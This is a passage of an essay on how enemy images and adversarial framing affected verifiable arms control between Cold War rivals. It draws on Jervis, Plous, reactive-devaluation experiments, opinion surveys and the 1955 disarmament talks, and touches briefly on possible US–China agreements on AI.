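# Enemy images and verifiable arms control: Cold War evidence and its bearing on AI agreements between rivals

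## Enemy images, verified agreements and how one could affect the other

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. Most of what we know about how rivals do this comes from the Cold War, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to about 1990. For much of that time the two governments were negotiating over nuclear tests, bombers, missiles or biological weapons, while each thought the other dangerous and dishonest and often said so. Some of the talks ended without agreement. Others produced treaties, a few of which let each country's inspectors into the other's missile bases.

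Mistrust may have caused the failures, and its easing the successes. But the record could also mean that mistrust was a sensible response to a rival who cheated, or that interests and technology settled the outcomes and each side's opinion of the other made little difference. The question has arisen again with artificial intelligence (AI), over which the United States and China compete. Any agreement between them on AI would have to survive a good deal of suspicion.

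### Private belief and public language

An enemy image is a settled belief that a rival state is hostile, aggressive and deceitful, and it shapes how the holder interprets the rival's conduct. Kenneth Boulding (1959) gave an early statement of the general idea in *National Images and International Systems*. Boulding, an economist, was amending Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, in which each nation's hostility changes at a rate that depends on the other's hostility. He pointed out that leaders cannot observe the other side's hostility directly, so they respond to their image of it, which can be wrong. He also noticed that most nations seem to feel that their enemies are more hostile to them than they are to their enemies, which cannot be true for both sides of a rivalry.

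Adversarial framing, by contrast, is public language that presents a rival as an enemy, or relations with it as a contest only one side can win, whether or not the speaker believes it. A leader who privately expects a rival to keep a bargain may still denounce that rival to win votes or a larger defence budget, and one who expects cheating may speak warmly to get a treaty approved. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, argued that domestic political structures often encourage leaders to promote distrust of a foreign enemy, because the distrust legitimises their rule or their foreign policy. Such language can limit the speaker's choices later. Boulding thought that the powerful have some ability to shape the images that ordinary people hold, but lose power if their own image diverges too far from the popular one.

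The historical evidence is hard to use because what leaders say can differ from what they believe. Boulding suggested that researchers could measure hostility between nations by analysing official messages, newspaper editorials, speeches and cartoons, but this method would mostly measure framing. The political scientist Robert Jervis warned in *War and Misperception* (1988) that a historian has to separate a leader's true beliefs from those "he merely wants others to believe he holds". He added that some leaders have no clear view at first and form one afterwards to fit what they have done. Private records are therefore better evidence than speeches of what a government believed, though speeches still help show what it could win support for at home.

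Inherent bad faith is an enemy image so firm that its holder reads even concessions as weakness or trickery. The standard example is John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959 and the subject of *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962). Reactive devaluation, a related but distinct term, means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. A person can do this with a single offer without holding a fixed theory of the adversary.

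The enemy image is only one of the images a government can have of another. In *Beyond the enemy image and spiral model*, Herrmann and Fischerkeller (1995) criticized psychological studies of foreign policy for relying too heavily on concepts specific to the Cold War, and proposed four further types of image, each with its own likely strategy. This is a reason for some care in applying Cold War findings to other pairs of rivals.

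### What verification has to do

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States need it because, as Oye (1985) put it in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, no authority stands above them and they cannot guarantee they will keep their promises.

Evidence about whether a rival is keeping an agreement comes mainly from national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, which it can use without anyone's permission to enter. A satellite can count missile silos, and a seismometer can register an underground explosion a continent away, but neither can show what is inside a closed building. That requires on-site inspection, in which inspectors from the other side or an international body visit a place where a violation could occur. Inspection involves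 a transparency-security trade-off, because monitoring close enough to catch cheating may also reveal what an enemy could exploit. American and Soviet negotiators had already met this difficulty by 1955.

Any monitoring system can miss a violation or raise a false alarm over something innocent. If a treaty bans underground nuclear tests, for example, analysts must decide how faint a tremor to treat as suspicious. With a low threshold, they will catch small explosions but also accuse the other side over earthquakes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more small tests, and reducing both errors takes better instruments or on-site inspections. An enemy image can affect the choice of threshold because someone who expects cheating will fear a missed violation far more than a false alarm.

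A missed violation does harm only if it changes the military position before the other side can find it and respond. Ten hidden missiles add little to a force of a thousand, but they might decide a war in a world that had abolished missiles. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve nonissues and twelve almost nonissues*, written when the world held almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, objected to total disarmament because anyone with hidden weapons would gain an extraordinary advantage. The workable standard is therefore detection in time to respond, and a state that starts out stronger has more time. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that states that can withstand being cheated can trust others more easily and need not act on the first ambiguous sign of menace. People disagree about how large this margin of safety is. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, opponents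 of a crash programme thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, but advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

### What the two sides want

Whether talks can succeed also depends on which outcomes each side prefers. If two states can each arm or show restraint, there are four possible outcomes, and three ways of ranking them matter here.

| Rank | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock | Perceptual dilemma |
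|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Only I arm | Only I arm | Both restrain |
| Second | Both restrain | Both arm | Only I arm |
| Third | Both arm | Both restrain | Both arm |
| Worst | Only you arm | Only you arm | Only you arm |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does best by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm, which is the third-best outcome for each, when mutual restraint would have given them the second-best. Jervis noted that if the game is played once, the only rational move is to defect, but that if it continues indefinitely, each side would give up its power to defect provided the other did too. Talks in a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore succeed between rivals who think badly of each other, as long as each can detect cheating and respond to it. Because both sides are tempted to cheat, the talks need monitoring, and a better opinion of the rival can't replace it.

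In a deadlock, at least one side would rather both sides arm than both hold back. It may want weapons to control an empire, or expect to win the arms race. Talks then fail, continue only for show, or produce limits on weapons that nobody wanted to build. Deadlock can arise without any misunderstanding, and clearing one up would not change the outcome.

In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1993) defined a perceptual dilemma as a situation in which both sides prefer mutual reductions to any other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. (Those conditions fix the best and worst outcomes; the table puts the middle two in the order that Jervis gave for a similar game.) Each side's mistaken belief about the other is then almost the only obstacle to agreement, and talks should succeed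 if something can correct it. Plous first drew the model from surveys of US senators and stand-ins for Soviet leaders, in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985). He argued that American and Soviet preferences resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War, and that the perceptual dilemma became the better model later.

These situations call for opposite policies but look much the same from outside, because in all of them both sides may arm and each may accuse the other of wanting superiority. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) treated arms races as varying both in the preferences behind them and in the uncertainties that complicate them, and a real case can easily mix the two.

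James Fearon raised a more basic objection to reasoning from such tables in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Analysts had concentrated on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a problem of enforcement, but states must first agree on terms, and there are usually many possible terms, some better for one side and some for the other. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but good terms are also worth more, which gives each side a reason to hold out for them. Talks can therefore drag on for years even between governments that judge each other correctly.

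### The security dilemma

Fear can also produce an arms race between states that want nothing from each other. Jervis called this the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening anyone, but the large navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. It posed this threat largely regardless of British intentions.

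Jervis illustrated the logic with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if everyone keeps to his post and they trap the stag, but one man who chases a rabbit ruins it for the rest. Each prefers the stag but will chase the rabbit if he doubts the others, and voicing that doubt gives them cause to doubt him. The last column of the table shows this ranking. The hunt can fail even if no hunter is wrong about what the others want, because the possibility that one of them might panic or misunderstand is enough. States also worry that a rival content with the status quo today may have other leaders tomorrow, and no government can bind its successors.

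British officials reasoned in these terms in a 1903 army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. They judged that Britain would gain if it alone built and be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. They favoured building and, as Jervis remarked, never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build. They may have left out mutual restraint because of an assumption about Russia, though the memorandum does not give the reason.

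### How an image survives the evidence

New information often fails to correct a wrong image. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) sets out fourteen hypotheses, most of them about why this happens. The central one is that decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into the theories and images they already have. This tendency is stronger when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. Jervis drew some support from a laboratory experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours of the suits reversed. People took longer to recognise a red spade than a normal card, and at first some mistook it for a normal card.

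Several of the other hypotheses bear on dealings between rivals. People are more likely to change their image of a rival when contradictory evidence arrives all at once than when it arrives piece by piece, because they can explain away each small piece. They tend to credit their own influence when a rival does something welcome, and to blame the rival's nature when it does something unwelcome. They assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious to everyone. They also overlook that evidence which fits their theory may fit another equally well. In 1940, for example, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and took their course as confirmation. The course was equally consistent with an invasion, which followed.

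Jervis did not think any of this showed that leaders were irrational. Nobody can interpret facts without a theory, and a scientist who dropped his theory at every odd reading would get nowhere. Someone who believes a state is aggressive has good reason to suspect its offers. Winston Churchill was right about Nazi Germany, but his method was no better than that of Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. On Jervis's account, both men fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into the view they already held.

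Jervis criticized the psychologist Charles Osgood, Boulding and others who explained the Cold War as a spiral of misperception. He thought their analysis rested largely on the assumption that the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo and acted aggressively out of fear, and that they offered little evidence for this assumption. Their opponents assumed the reverse. The two camps disagreed more about Soviet intentions than about psychology or values, and no general theory of perception could settle that disagreement.

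### What a concession can prove

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a reasonable person's suspicion should move. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a rival is acting in bad faith. The rival makes a concession. The observer thinks that a bad-faith state would make such a concession with probability 0.8, since it costs little and looks good, and a good-faith state with probability 0.9. The revised probability of bad faith is

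(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.72 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 89%.

The concession has moved the observer by about one percentage point, and he has made no mistake. Now suppose that the concession would be painful for a state with hostile aims, so that a bad-faith rival would make it with probability only 0.2. The sum becomes

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 67%.

How much a concession changes the observer's odds depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods. The observer began with odds of nine to one on bad faith. The easy concession multiplies those odds by 8/9 and the painful one by 2/9. If each concession counted as independent evidence, it would take two painful ones or nineteen easy ones to bring the odds below even.

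A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take. Expense alone does not make a signal costly in this sense. If a government planning an attack would also scrap a thousand obsolete tanks, an observer learns nothing from seeing them scrapped, however large the gesture. Letting foreign inspectors into secret sites is more informative, because a government that meant to cheat would have much to lose by it.

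Jervis's account of the 1930s follows the same pattern. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, his conduct fitted both the theory that he wanted to unite the Germans and the theory that his ambitions had no limit. The takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1939 fitted only the second theory, and it changed the appeasers' minds.

The arithmetic also shows where an enemy image can do harm that Bayes' rule does not justify. High initial suspicion only slows learning. An observer who was 99% sure of bad faith would still be about 96% sure after the painful concession, but further ones would lower the figure. An assumption of inherent bad faith changes the likelihoods themselves. If the observer decides that a treacherous rival would make even the painful concession with probability 0.9, as a trick or out of weakness, that is the same probability as for a sincere rival. The likelihood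 ratio is then one, and no number of concessions will change the observer's mind. A milder form of the error is to dismiss each small concession separately and never add them up.

This is why proposals for breaking a spiral tend to rely on action. In Osgood's strategy, GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), one side announces limited unilateral concessions and invites the other to reciprocate. Larson favoured either a consistent policy of unilateral concessions or a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk. Both ideas should work better in a perceptual dilemma than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) reported that result from a laboratory game. In deadlock, they would only give the rival an advantage.

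### What the cases can test

The most familiar claim is that hostile images block agreements. Leaders who expect deceit do not explore offers, or they ask for terms they know the other side will refuse. Showing this in a particular case requires evidence of what Larson calls a missed opportunity, at least one alternative that both parties preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. Finding hostility and failure together is not enough, because if one side wanted to go on arming, no such alternative existed.

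A weaker and seemingly more plausible claim is that hostile images raise the demand for verification. Suppose a monitoring system wrongly accuses an honest state 5% of the time, and a government will accept a treaty only if a clean report would lower its estimate of the chance of cheating to 1% or less. If the government's initial estimate is 10%, the system must catch about 91% of violations. If its initial estimate is 50%, the system must catch about 99%. Those last few percentage points may require inspectors inside the other side's buildings. Such a demand can wreck a negotiation, but if the other side agrees to it, it can also produce a treaty that no longer depends on trust.

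Hostility towards a rival may even help a treaty win ratification after the talks end. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and a president with a long record of denouncing the rival is hard to accuse of naivety. A president without that record may have to offer more concessions to win the same votes, usually extra defence spending. These additional concessions are the ratification premium. This claim is about reputation and public language, so it can hold even if hostile private beliefs only harm the talks.

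Finally, the enemy image is sometimes accurate. Jervis suspected that states tend to see others as more hostile than they are, but he did not conclude that leaders should always correct for this, because one mistake can do more harm than the other. If being deceived would be ten times as bad as a needless arms race, a leader does better to act on suspicion whenever the chance of deception seems higher than about 9%. Accuracy is also hard to judge afterwards. Intentions may stay unclear even after archives open, and a leader who thought a rival *probably* aggressive has not been proved wrong if it turns out to have been peaceful. Jervis added that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war.

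Other explanations compete with all of these, and in them the image has little effect. The two sides may have had conflicting interests, so that no treaty would have served both. They may have wanted the same thing and reasonably feared that the other would change course. They may have agreed on the aim but disagreed about the terms. The treaty may have become possible only once there were instruments for checking a limit. Military services, weapons laboratories or legislators may have had the power to stop an agreement that the leaders wanted. Or a new leader or a strained budget may have changed what a government wanted from the talks, and a friendlier image of the rival may have followed from that change.

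## Experiments and surveys on proposals from an enemy

Historians can seldom tell whether a government rejected a rival's offer because of its terms or because of who made it. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the terms the same and changing only who is said to have proposed them. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger of Stanford University, who proposed reactive devaluation in 1988, reported experiments of this kind, including one on nuclear weapons.

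### One arms plan under three names

Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic, bilateral cuts in nuclear arms. They told some people that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and others that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Of those told it was Reagan's plan, 90% thought it would favour the United States or be even-handed, compared with 80% of those told it was the analysts' and 44% of those told it was Gorbachev's.

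A gap of 46 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with thirty people in each group, it would be more than four times its standard error, a measure of how much a figure varies from sample to sample. The ten-point gap between Reagan and the analysts is less certain, and would be statistically significant by the usual test only if each group had about a hundred people or more.

The Soviet Union was a party to the plan in every version, so anyone who expected Moscow to cheat had reason to dislike it whoever proposed it. Yet when the plan carried Reagan's name, nine in ten people thought it was fair or better than fair to the United States. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people refuse bargains with an enemy, and better evidence that they think less of bargains an enemy proposes. Fear of cheating could still explain part of the gap, because a Soviet leader who intended to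 cheat might be keener to propose such a plan. The experiment also had no version from a friendly foreign leader, so it's hard to know how much of the drop came from Soviet hostility and how much from Gorbachev being a foreigner.

### Why people mark an offer down

One proposed cause is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It could explain why each side in a fair exchange thinks it is giving up too much. But the Americans in the street experiment would have given up the same weapons under Reagan's plan as under Gorbachev's, so loss aversion alone can't explain why they responded differently to the two plans.

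Naive realism fits that difference better. People tend to treat their own view of a dispute as plain fact, so they think anyone who disagrees is biased and expect an opponent's plan to be slanted. Attitude polarization may add to this, since people on opposite sides can move further apart after looking at the same material.

People sometimes devalue a proposal even when it doesn't come from an enemy. During a controversy at Stanford over the university's investments in apartheid South Africa, researchers asked students to rate possible divestment plans, including the one the university eventually chose. The students rated the plans more highly when they were hypothetical than after the university had announced its decision. A rival's offer may therefore lose its appeal once it is made for reasons other than enmity.

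### When the discount is reasonable

Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, point out that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can sensibly consider who supports it. An enemy's support may be a sign that the enemy would get most of the benefit.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much the pedestrians would have had to infer from Gorbachev's name. Suppose an American hears that analysts wrote the plan and thinks there is an 80% chance (odds of four to one) that it does not disadvantage the United States. For Gorbachev's name to lower that to 44%, he would have to believe that Gorbachev was about five times as likely to propose such a plan if it disadvantaged the United States as if it did not. This is only an illustration, because the survey figures are shares of people and not one person's probabilities. By the same reasoning, Reagan's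 name should raise the rating, as it seems to have done, since an American president would tend to propose terms that suit his own country.

Whether a factor of five is too much depends on what the pedestrians knew. A person who hears only that a plan involves drastic cuts does not know which missiles each side would scrap, but the government behind the plan presumably does, so knowing who proposed it is informative. A reasonable discount should shrink as the terms become clearer, and should be much smaller for an official who has the full text and a good analysis of it. Malhotra and Ginges cite research in which negotiators devalued other people's offers even when the proposal contained little or no ambiguity, and even when they did not see the other party as an opponent. They also cite Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, for the finding that negotiators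 judge an identical proposal more harshly after the other party has offered it than before. If it was already obvious that the other party was willing to offer those terms, the offer should have changed their judgment little.

US Congressman Floyd Spence took this inference to its limit. He said of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the superpowers that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their best interests, and that such a treaty "cannot be in our best interest". This follows if every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, an assumption psychologists call a fixed-pie belief. On that assumption no treaty could be worth signing, because any terms the Soviets accepted would be bad for the United States.

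Spence's assumption is wrong in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a rival has some reason to keep a treaty that serves its interests. His suspicion would be better supported in a deadlock, because the rival is likely to accept only limits that require it to give up little.

### Israeli and Palestinian peace plans

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, ran the same type of test with peace plans from an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs devalued a Palestinian plan to a similar degree when they thought the other side had written it.

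Israel had drafted the plan, so the participants marked down their own side's terms. The result shows that such an inference can turn people against terms they would otherwise have liked better, which is the harm that matters in a negotiation. It does not prove that the participants were irrational, because they may have reasoned sensibly from a false label.

Maoz and colleagues also found that nationality alone did not explain people's suspicion of a proposal. When they attributed one to a dovish Israeli government, Jewish hawks joined Arabs in seeing it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. The researchers also examined whether people interpreted the terms themselves differently depending on the supposed author. In an arms treaty, for example, readers might take "adequate inspection" to mean a token visit if they think the rival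 wrote it, but engineers opening missile canisters if they think their own negotiators did.

Malhotra and Ginges instead tested the effect of information about whether the enemy liked the agreement. In spring 2006 a survey firm telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a plan for a two-state solution that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003. Interviewers asked each person to imagine one of three situations for Israeli opinion (polls showed that most supported the accords, polls showed that most opposed them, or no poll figures existed) and one of the same three for Palestinian opinion, which made nine groups of 42 to 50 people. The table gives the share of each group who said they would vote for the accords.

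| | Most Palestinians support | No Palestinian figures | Most Palestinians oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| No Israeli figures | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| Most Israelis oppose | 36% | 30% | 52% |

On average, Israelis' support for the accords did not differ significantly according to what they heard about Palestinian opinion. 48% were in favour when they heard that most Palestinians supported the accords, and 52% when they heard that most opposed them. A fixed-pie belief should have made the accords less popular among Israelis who heard that Palestinians liked them. Other Israelis' views mattered more, with support falling from 57% in the top row to 39% in the bottom row.

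Malhotra and Ginges think that people also consider whether a deal will work. A deal that one side hates may never take effect, even if the other side likes it. In the three groups where opinion on the two sides matched, 55% would have voted for the accords, compared with 46% in the other groups. People in the matched groups were more likely to think that both sides would carry out the agreement, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference in votes. Similarly, an arms control treaty that one party feels is unfair gives that party a motive to cheat or withdraw.

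The evidence for this is weaker than the argument for it. The nine-point difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, and much of it comes from a single condition, in which majorities on both sides opposed the accords and 52% of participants would vote for them. The imagined polls also barely changed beliefs about Palestinian support. On a seven-point scale, agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords averaged 3.5 among people told that they did and 3.0 among people told that they didn't. Because beliefs changed so little, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the enemy's approval. Another experiment, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, did find such an effect. Israeli Jews read a news report about an Israeli concession, and their rating of the concession changed with whether the report said that the other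 side had accepted or rejected it.

In *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*, Maoz and McCauley surveyed a national sample of 550 Israeli Jews about the solutions under public discussion in 2002. People who held the fixed-pie belief that any improvement for Palestinians must come at Israel's expense were more hostile to compromise. This is a correlation, so the belief may turn people against compromise, or people who already oppose compromise may adopt the belief because it justifies their position.

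### What legislators thought the superpowers wanted

All these studies measured public opinion of particular plans. Plous surveyed senators and surrogates for the Soviet elite about what each superpower wanted from the arms race as a whole. In 1985 Plous supplemented this survey with a review of both countries' political declarations, and concluded that a perceptual dilemma might best describe the arms race.

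His survey is better evidence of what each side believed about the other than of what it wanted for itself. If senators said that the Soviet Union would most like to arm alone, that shows what they believed about Moscow, or at least what they were willing to tell a researcher. Their answers about American aims are harder to use, because few politicians would admit to hoping that the Soviet Union would disarm while their own country built more weapons. Even if the superpowers really were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, respondents who gave the respectable answer about their own side and a suspicious answer about the other would have produced exactly the pattern of a perceptual dilemma.

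The use of surrogates makes the Soviet half of the evidence even weaker, because anyone standing in for a closed leadership has to guess at its preferences or repeat its public position. Public declarations can't establish what the leadership preferred, since a government that wanted superiority would also have said it wanted peace. The questions also concerned disarmament in general, and a senator may sincerely prefer mutual reductions to everything else but reject every actual set of terms. Senators did not conduct the negotiations either, but this matters less because 34 of them could block a treaty. If enough senators believed that Moscow wanted only to arm alone, they could affect the outcome whether or not the negotiators agreed with them.

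For his 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. These legislators had less need to flatter either superpower than its own politicians did. Plous presented the results as further support for the perceptual dilemma. But Australia and Israel were both close to the United States, and their legislators had no special access to Soviet intentions. In another Australian survey, of federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups, respondents saw a Prisoner's Dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual dilemma. They also often thought both countries were aggressive.

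These surveys support the view that influential people were suspicious of the rival superpower. They are much weaker evidence that those suspicions were wrong, because showing that would require private records.

### An arms race in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which situation the players are in. Plous used this in 1987 to compare two strategies for dealing with a suspicious opponent. The strategy he called Status Quo matched what the opponent did, while Disarmament Initiatives began with a period of unconditional cooperation before matching. Some subjects faced these strategies in a Prisoner's Dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma.

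Matching kept the competition going in both games, and it sustained competitive attitudes and emotions as well as competitive moves. In a perceptual dilemma, this could happen because a player who expects the other side to arm will arm first as a precaution. When the other side copies the move, the first player concludes that he was right, although the other side armed in response to him.

If the other side opens with unconditional cooperation, it breaks this loop, because the player sees it hold back even while he arms, which is a costly signal. This opening produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player may correctly conclude that the other side is peaceful and still gain by taking advantage of it.

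The experiment is good evidence that the right strategy depends on what the two sides want, but it cannot show which game the superpowers were playing. It also leaves out the central difficulty of arms control, which is that governments are often unsure what their rivals have done. A government cannot reliably match a move it is unsure of, and a rival has little reason to change its mind because of a concession it cannot verify. Laboratory players also do not risk losing a war. Plous's later proposal for a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives partly answers this last objection, because the time limit caps the loss if the rival exploits the concessions.

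### Giving people an enemy

The studies so far used enemies that people already had, but to find out what an enemy image does by itself, a researcher has to create one. Richard Herrmann, who had earlier argued that political psychology relied too much on the enemy image, tried this with three colleagues in *Images in International Relations* (Herrmann, Voss and colleagues, 1997). They started from the theory that people form an image of another country from its relative power, its culture and the threat or opportunity it seems to present. They tested four images, called enemy, ally, colony and degenerate. A colony was a weak country open to exploitation, and a degenerate was one that looked strong but lacked the will to use its strength.

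The study examined whether the parts of each image belong together, whether the image affects how people interpret new information, and whether it leads to particular policies. Three of the four images worked as unified schemata, sets of connected beliefs in which one part brings the others with it. Even inexperienced analysts used them. For the enemy image, people's feelings and beliefs together predicted which policy they chose.

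If the parts of an image come as a set, listeners who hear that a rival is powerful and threatening may assume it is also deceitful, even if the speaker never says so. The role of feeling also suggests that an accurate briefing on the rival's capabilities might not be enough to change someone's preferred policy.

Schafer (1997), in *Images and policy preferences*, tested more directly whether such images cause tougher choices. Before placing subjects in a simulated international conflict, he primed them with material that led some to see the history between the two countries as hostile, and some to see the other country as culturally different. Subjects with a hostile history in mind formed more negative attitudes and chose tougher policies. Cultural difference also produced negative attitudes whether or not the history was hostile, but it led to tougher policies only when it was.

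Schafer assigned the images himself, so his result is stronger evidence of cause than any correlation between opinions. But he measured policy on a single scale from cooperation to conflict. A demand for intrusive inspections has no clear place on that scale because it can either wreck a treaty or make it acceptable.

### Russia and China in recent surveys

Recent polls show that Americans can think badly of a rival and still want to negotiate with it. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024, *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*) surveyed 1,000 US adults in September and October 2023, more than a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. 14% opposed negotiating a replacement for New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and 88% favoured talks on a treaty with China. In both cases, support for talks was at least 84% among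 Republicans, Democrats and independents.

Fear of cheating was the most common objection among the few who opposed talks. It was the most compelling reason for 29% of those opposed to talks with Russia and 39% of those opposed to talks with China. These percentages represent roughly forty or fifty people in each case, too few to say much about why Americans reject arms control. Another 22% of opponents thought Russia did not deserve talks because of its behaviour towards Ukraine or NATO countries, an objection that inspections could not address.

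Support for talks is also weak evidence of how people would react to an actual text. Only 15% of the sample were sure they knew what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. After the researchers described the treaty, 94% called it important for American security. Smetana and colleagues expect that politicians and experts could easily change attitudes based on so little knowledge, particularly by raising the fear of cheating. They cite the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as an agreement that became a partisan issue in this way.

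Russia's name did not seem to reduce support much in a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters, published in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* (2026). Just before New START expired, the pollsters asked about Russia's proposal that both countries keep observing the treaty's limits for at least another year. A large majority, including 85% of Donald Trump's voters, thought the president should agree. The question was too different from the one about Gorbachev to compare this result with his 44%. The United States had already accepted the limits in the 2026 proposal, so respondents had less reason to be suspicious. The poll also had no comparison group that saw the same offer without Russia's name, so it can't show how much the name reduced support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers,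 was one of the poll's two sponsors.

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* reports a survey experiment on 1,219 Americans about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the US government opposes. Exposure to the government's arguments, especially those about security and institutions, increased opposition to the treaty's ban on possessing nuclear weapons but had little effect on people's underlying dislike of such weapons. The messages criticized a treaty and did not describe a rival, so the result concerns elite influence more than adversarial framing.

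Experiments that test a single message probably exaggerate its effect in a real debate, where opponents respond. In a 2025 experiment on American support for using nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan and Ben Valentino paired arguments with counterarguments. Valentino said most messages had limited effects, "largely washed out by counterarguments", according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs. The exception was a warning that American use would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States or its allies. A hostile description of a rival might likewise lose its effect once someone defends the treaty, or it might remain effective, as the warning about precedent did.

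Public opinion can also influence decision-makers. *Atomic Responsiveness* describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials, in which high public support made them noticeably more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a state without nuclear weapons. The effect was weaker for retaliation. The same officials might not respond as strongly to public opinion on a treaty, but the result is a reason not to dismiss surveys of the public.

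None of these studies asked about an agreement on AI, and none varied whether people first read that their country was in an AI race with China. An experiment that applied to such an agreement would have to separately vary the description of China, the author of the proposal and the strength of the inspections. Otherwise a fall in support could mean that people reject any bargain with an enemy, that they distrust terms the enemy wrote, or that they would accept the same terms with better monitoring.

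## The 1955 disarmament talks and Open Skies

In May 1955 the Soviet Union offered the Western powers a disarmament plan assembled largely from their own proposals. Psychologists deliberately create much the same situation when they attribute a home government's peace plan to an enemy. The American delegate welcomed the offer, but within four months his government had suspended its earlier positions, and no treaty followed. American leaders may have distrusted the Soviet Union too much to use the concession, or they may have preferred to stay armed. The declassified records contain evidence for both explanations.

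### The Soviet offer of 10 May

The talks took place in a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission, whose members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. When the subcommittee reconvened on 25 February 1955, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, appeared to go back on his government's willingness to negotiate from a British and French memorandum. In March the Soviet side returned to the memorandum and proposed a plan that resembled the Western one in many ways. Both plans began with a freeze on military forces and spending, but the two sides disagreed about which date's levels to use and whether the freeze should include armaments.

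The Soviet offer of 10 May resolved much of the remaining disagreement. It accepted the Western manpower ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted the British and French timetable, under which a ban on nuclear weapons would take effect only after the states had made three-quarters of their conventional cuts. Under the offer, an international body would station inspectors at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could see a country massing its forces for an attack.

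Some of the terms were still hard for Washington to accept. The Soviet plan would have closed military bases on foreign soil, on which American strategy in Europe and Asia depended. It listed an end to nuclear tests among its first steps but, in the American view, provided no safeguards for it. The Soviet government also admitted in the proposal that a state could evade international control and make nuclear weapons in secret. Inspectors at railway junctions would not have found bombs that a government had hidden years earlier.

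On 18 May James Wadsworth, the deputy American representative, said the Soviet Union had largely accepted ideas that the United States had long put forward. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, judged that the two sides were by then close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty. That seems right for the size of armies and the order of the disarmament steps, but less so for how to verify a nuclear ban.

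### What American officials said in private

American officials had serious doubts before they saw this offer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954), the heads of the armed services, reminded Defense Secretary Charles Wilson of their view that any disarmament agreement with Moscow would seriously harm American security. They based this view on "the entire pattern of past Soviet conduct" and the state of international relations at the time.

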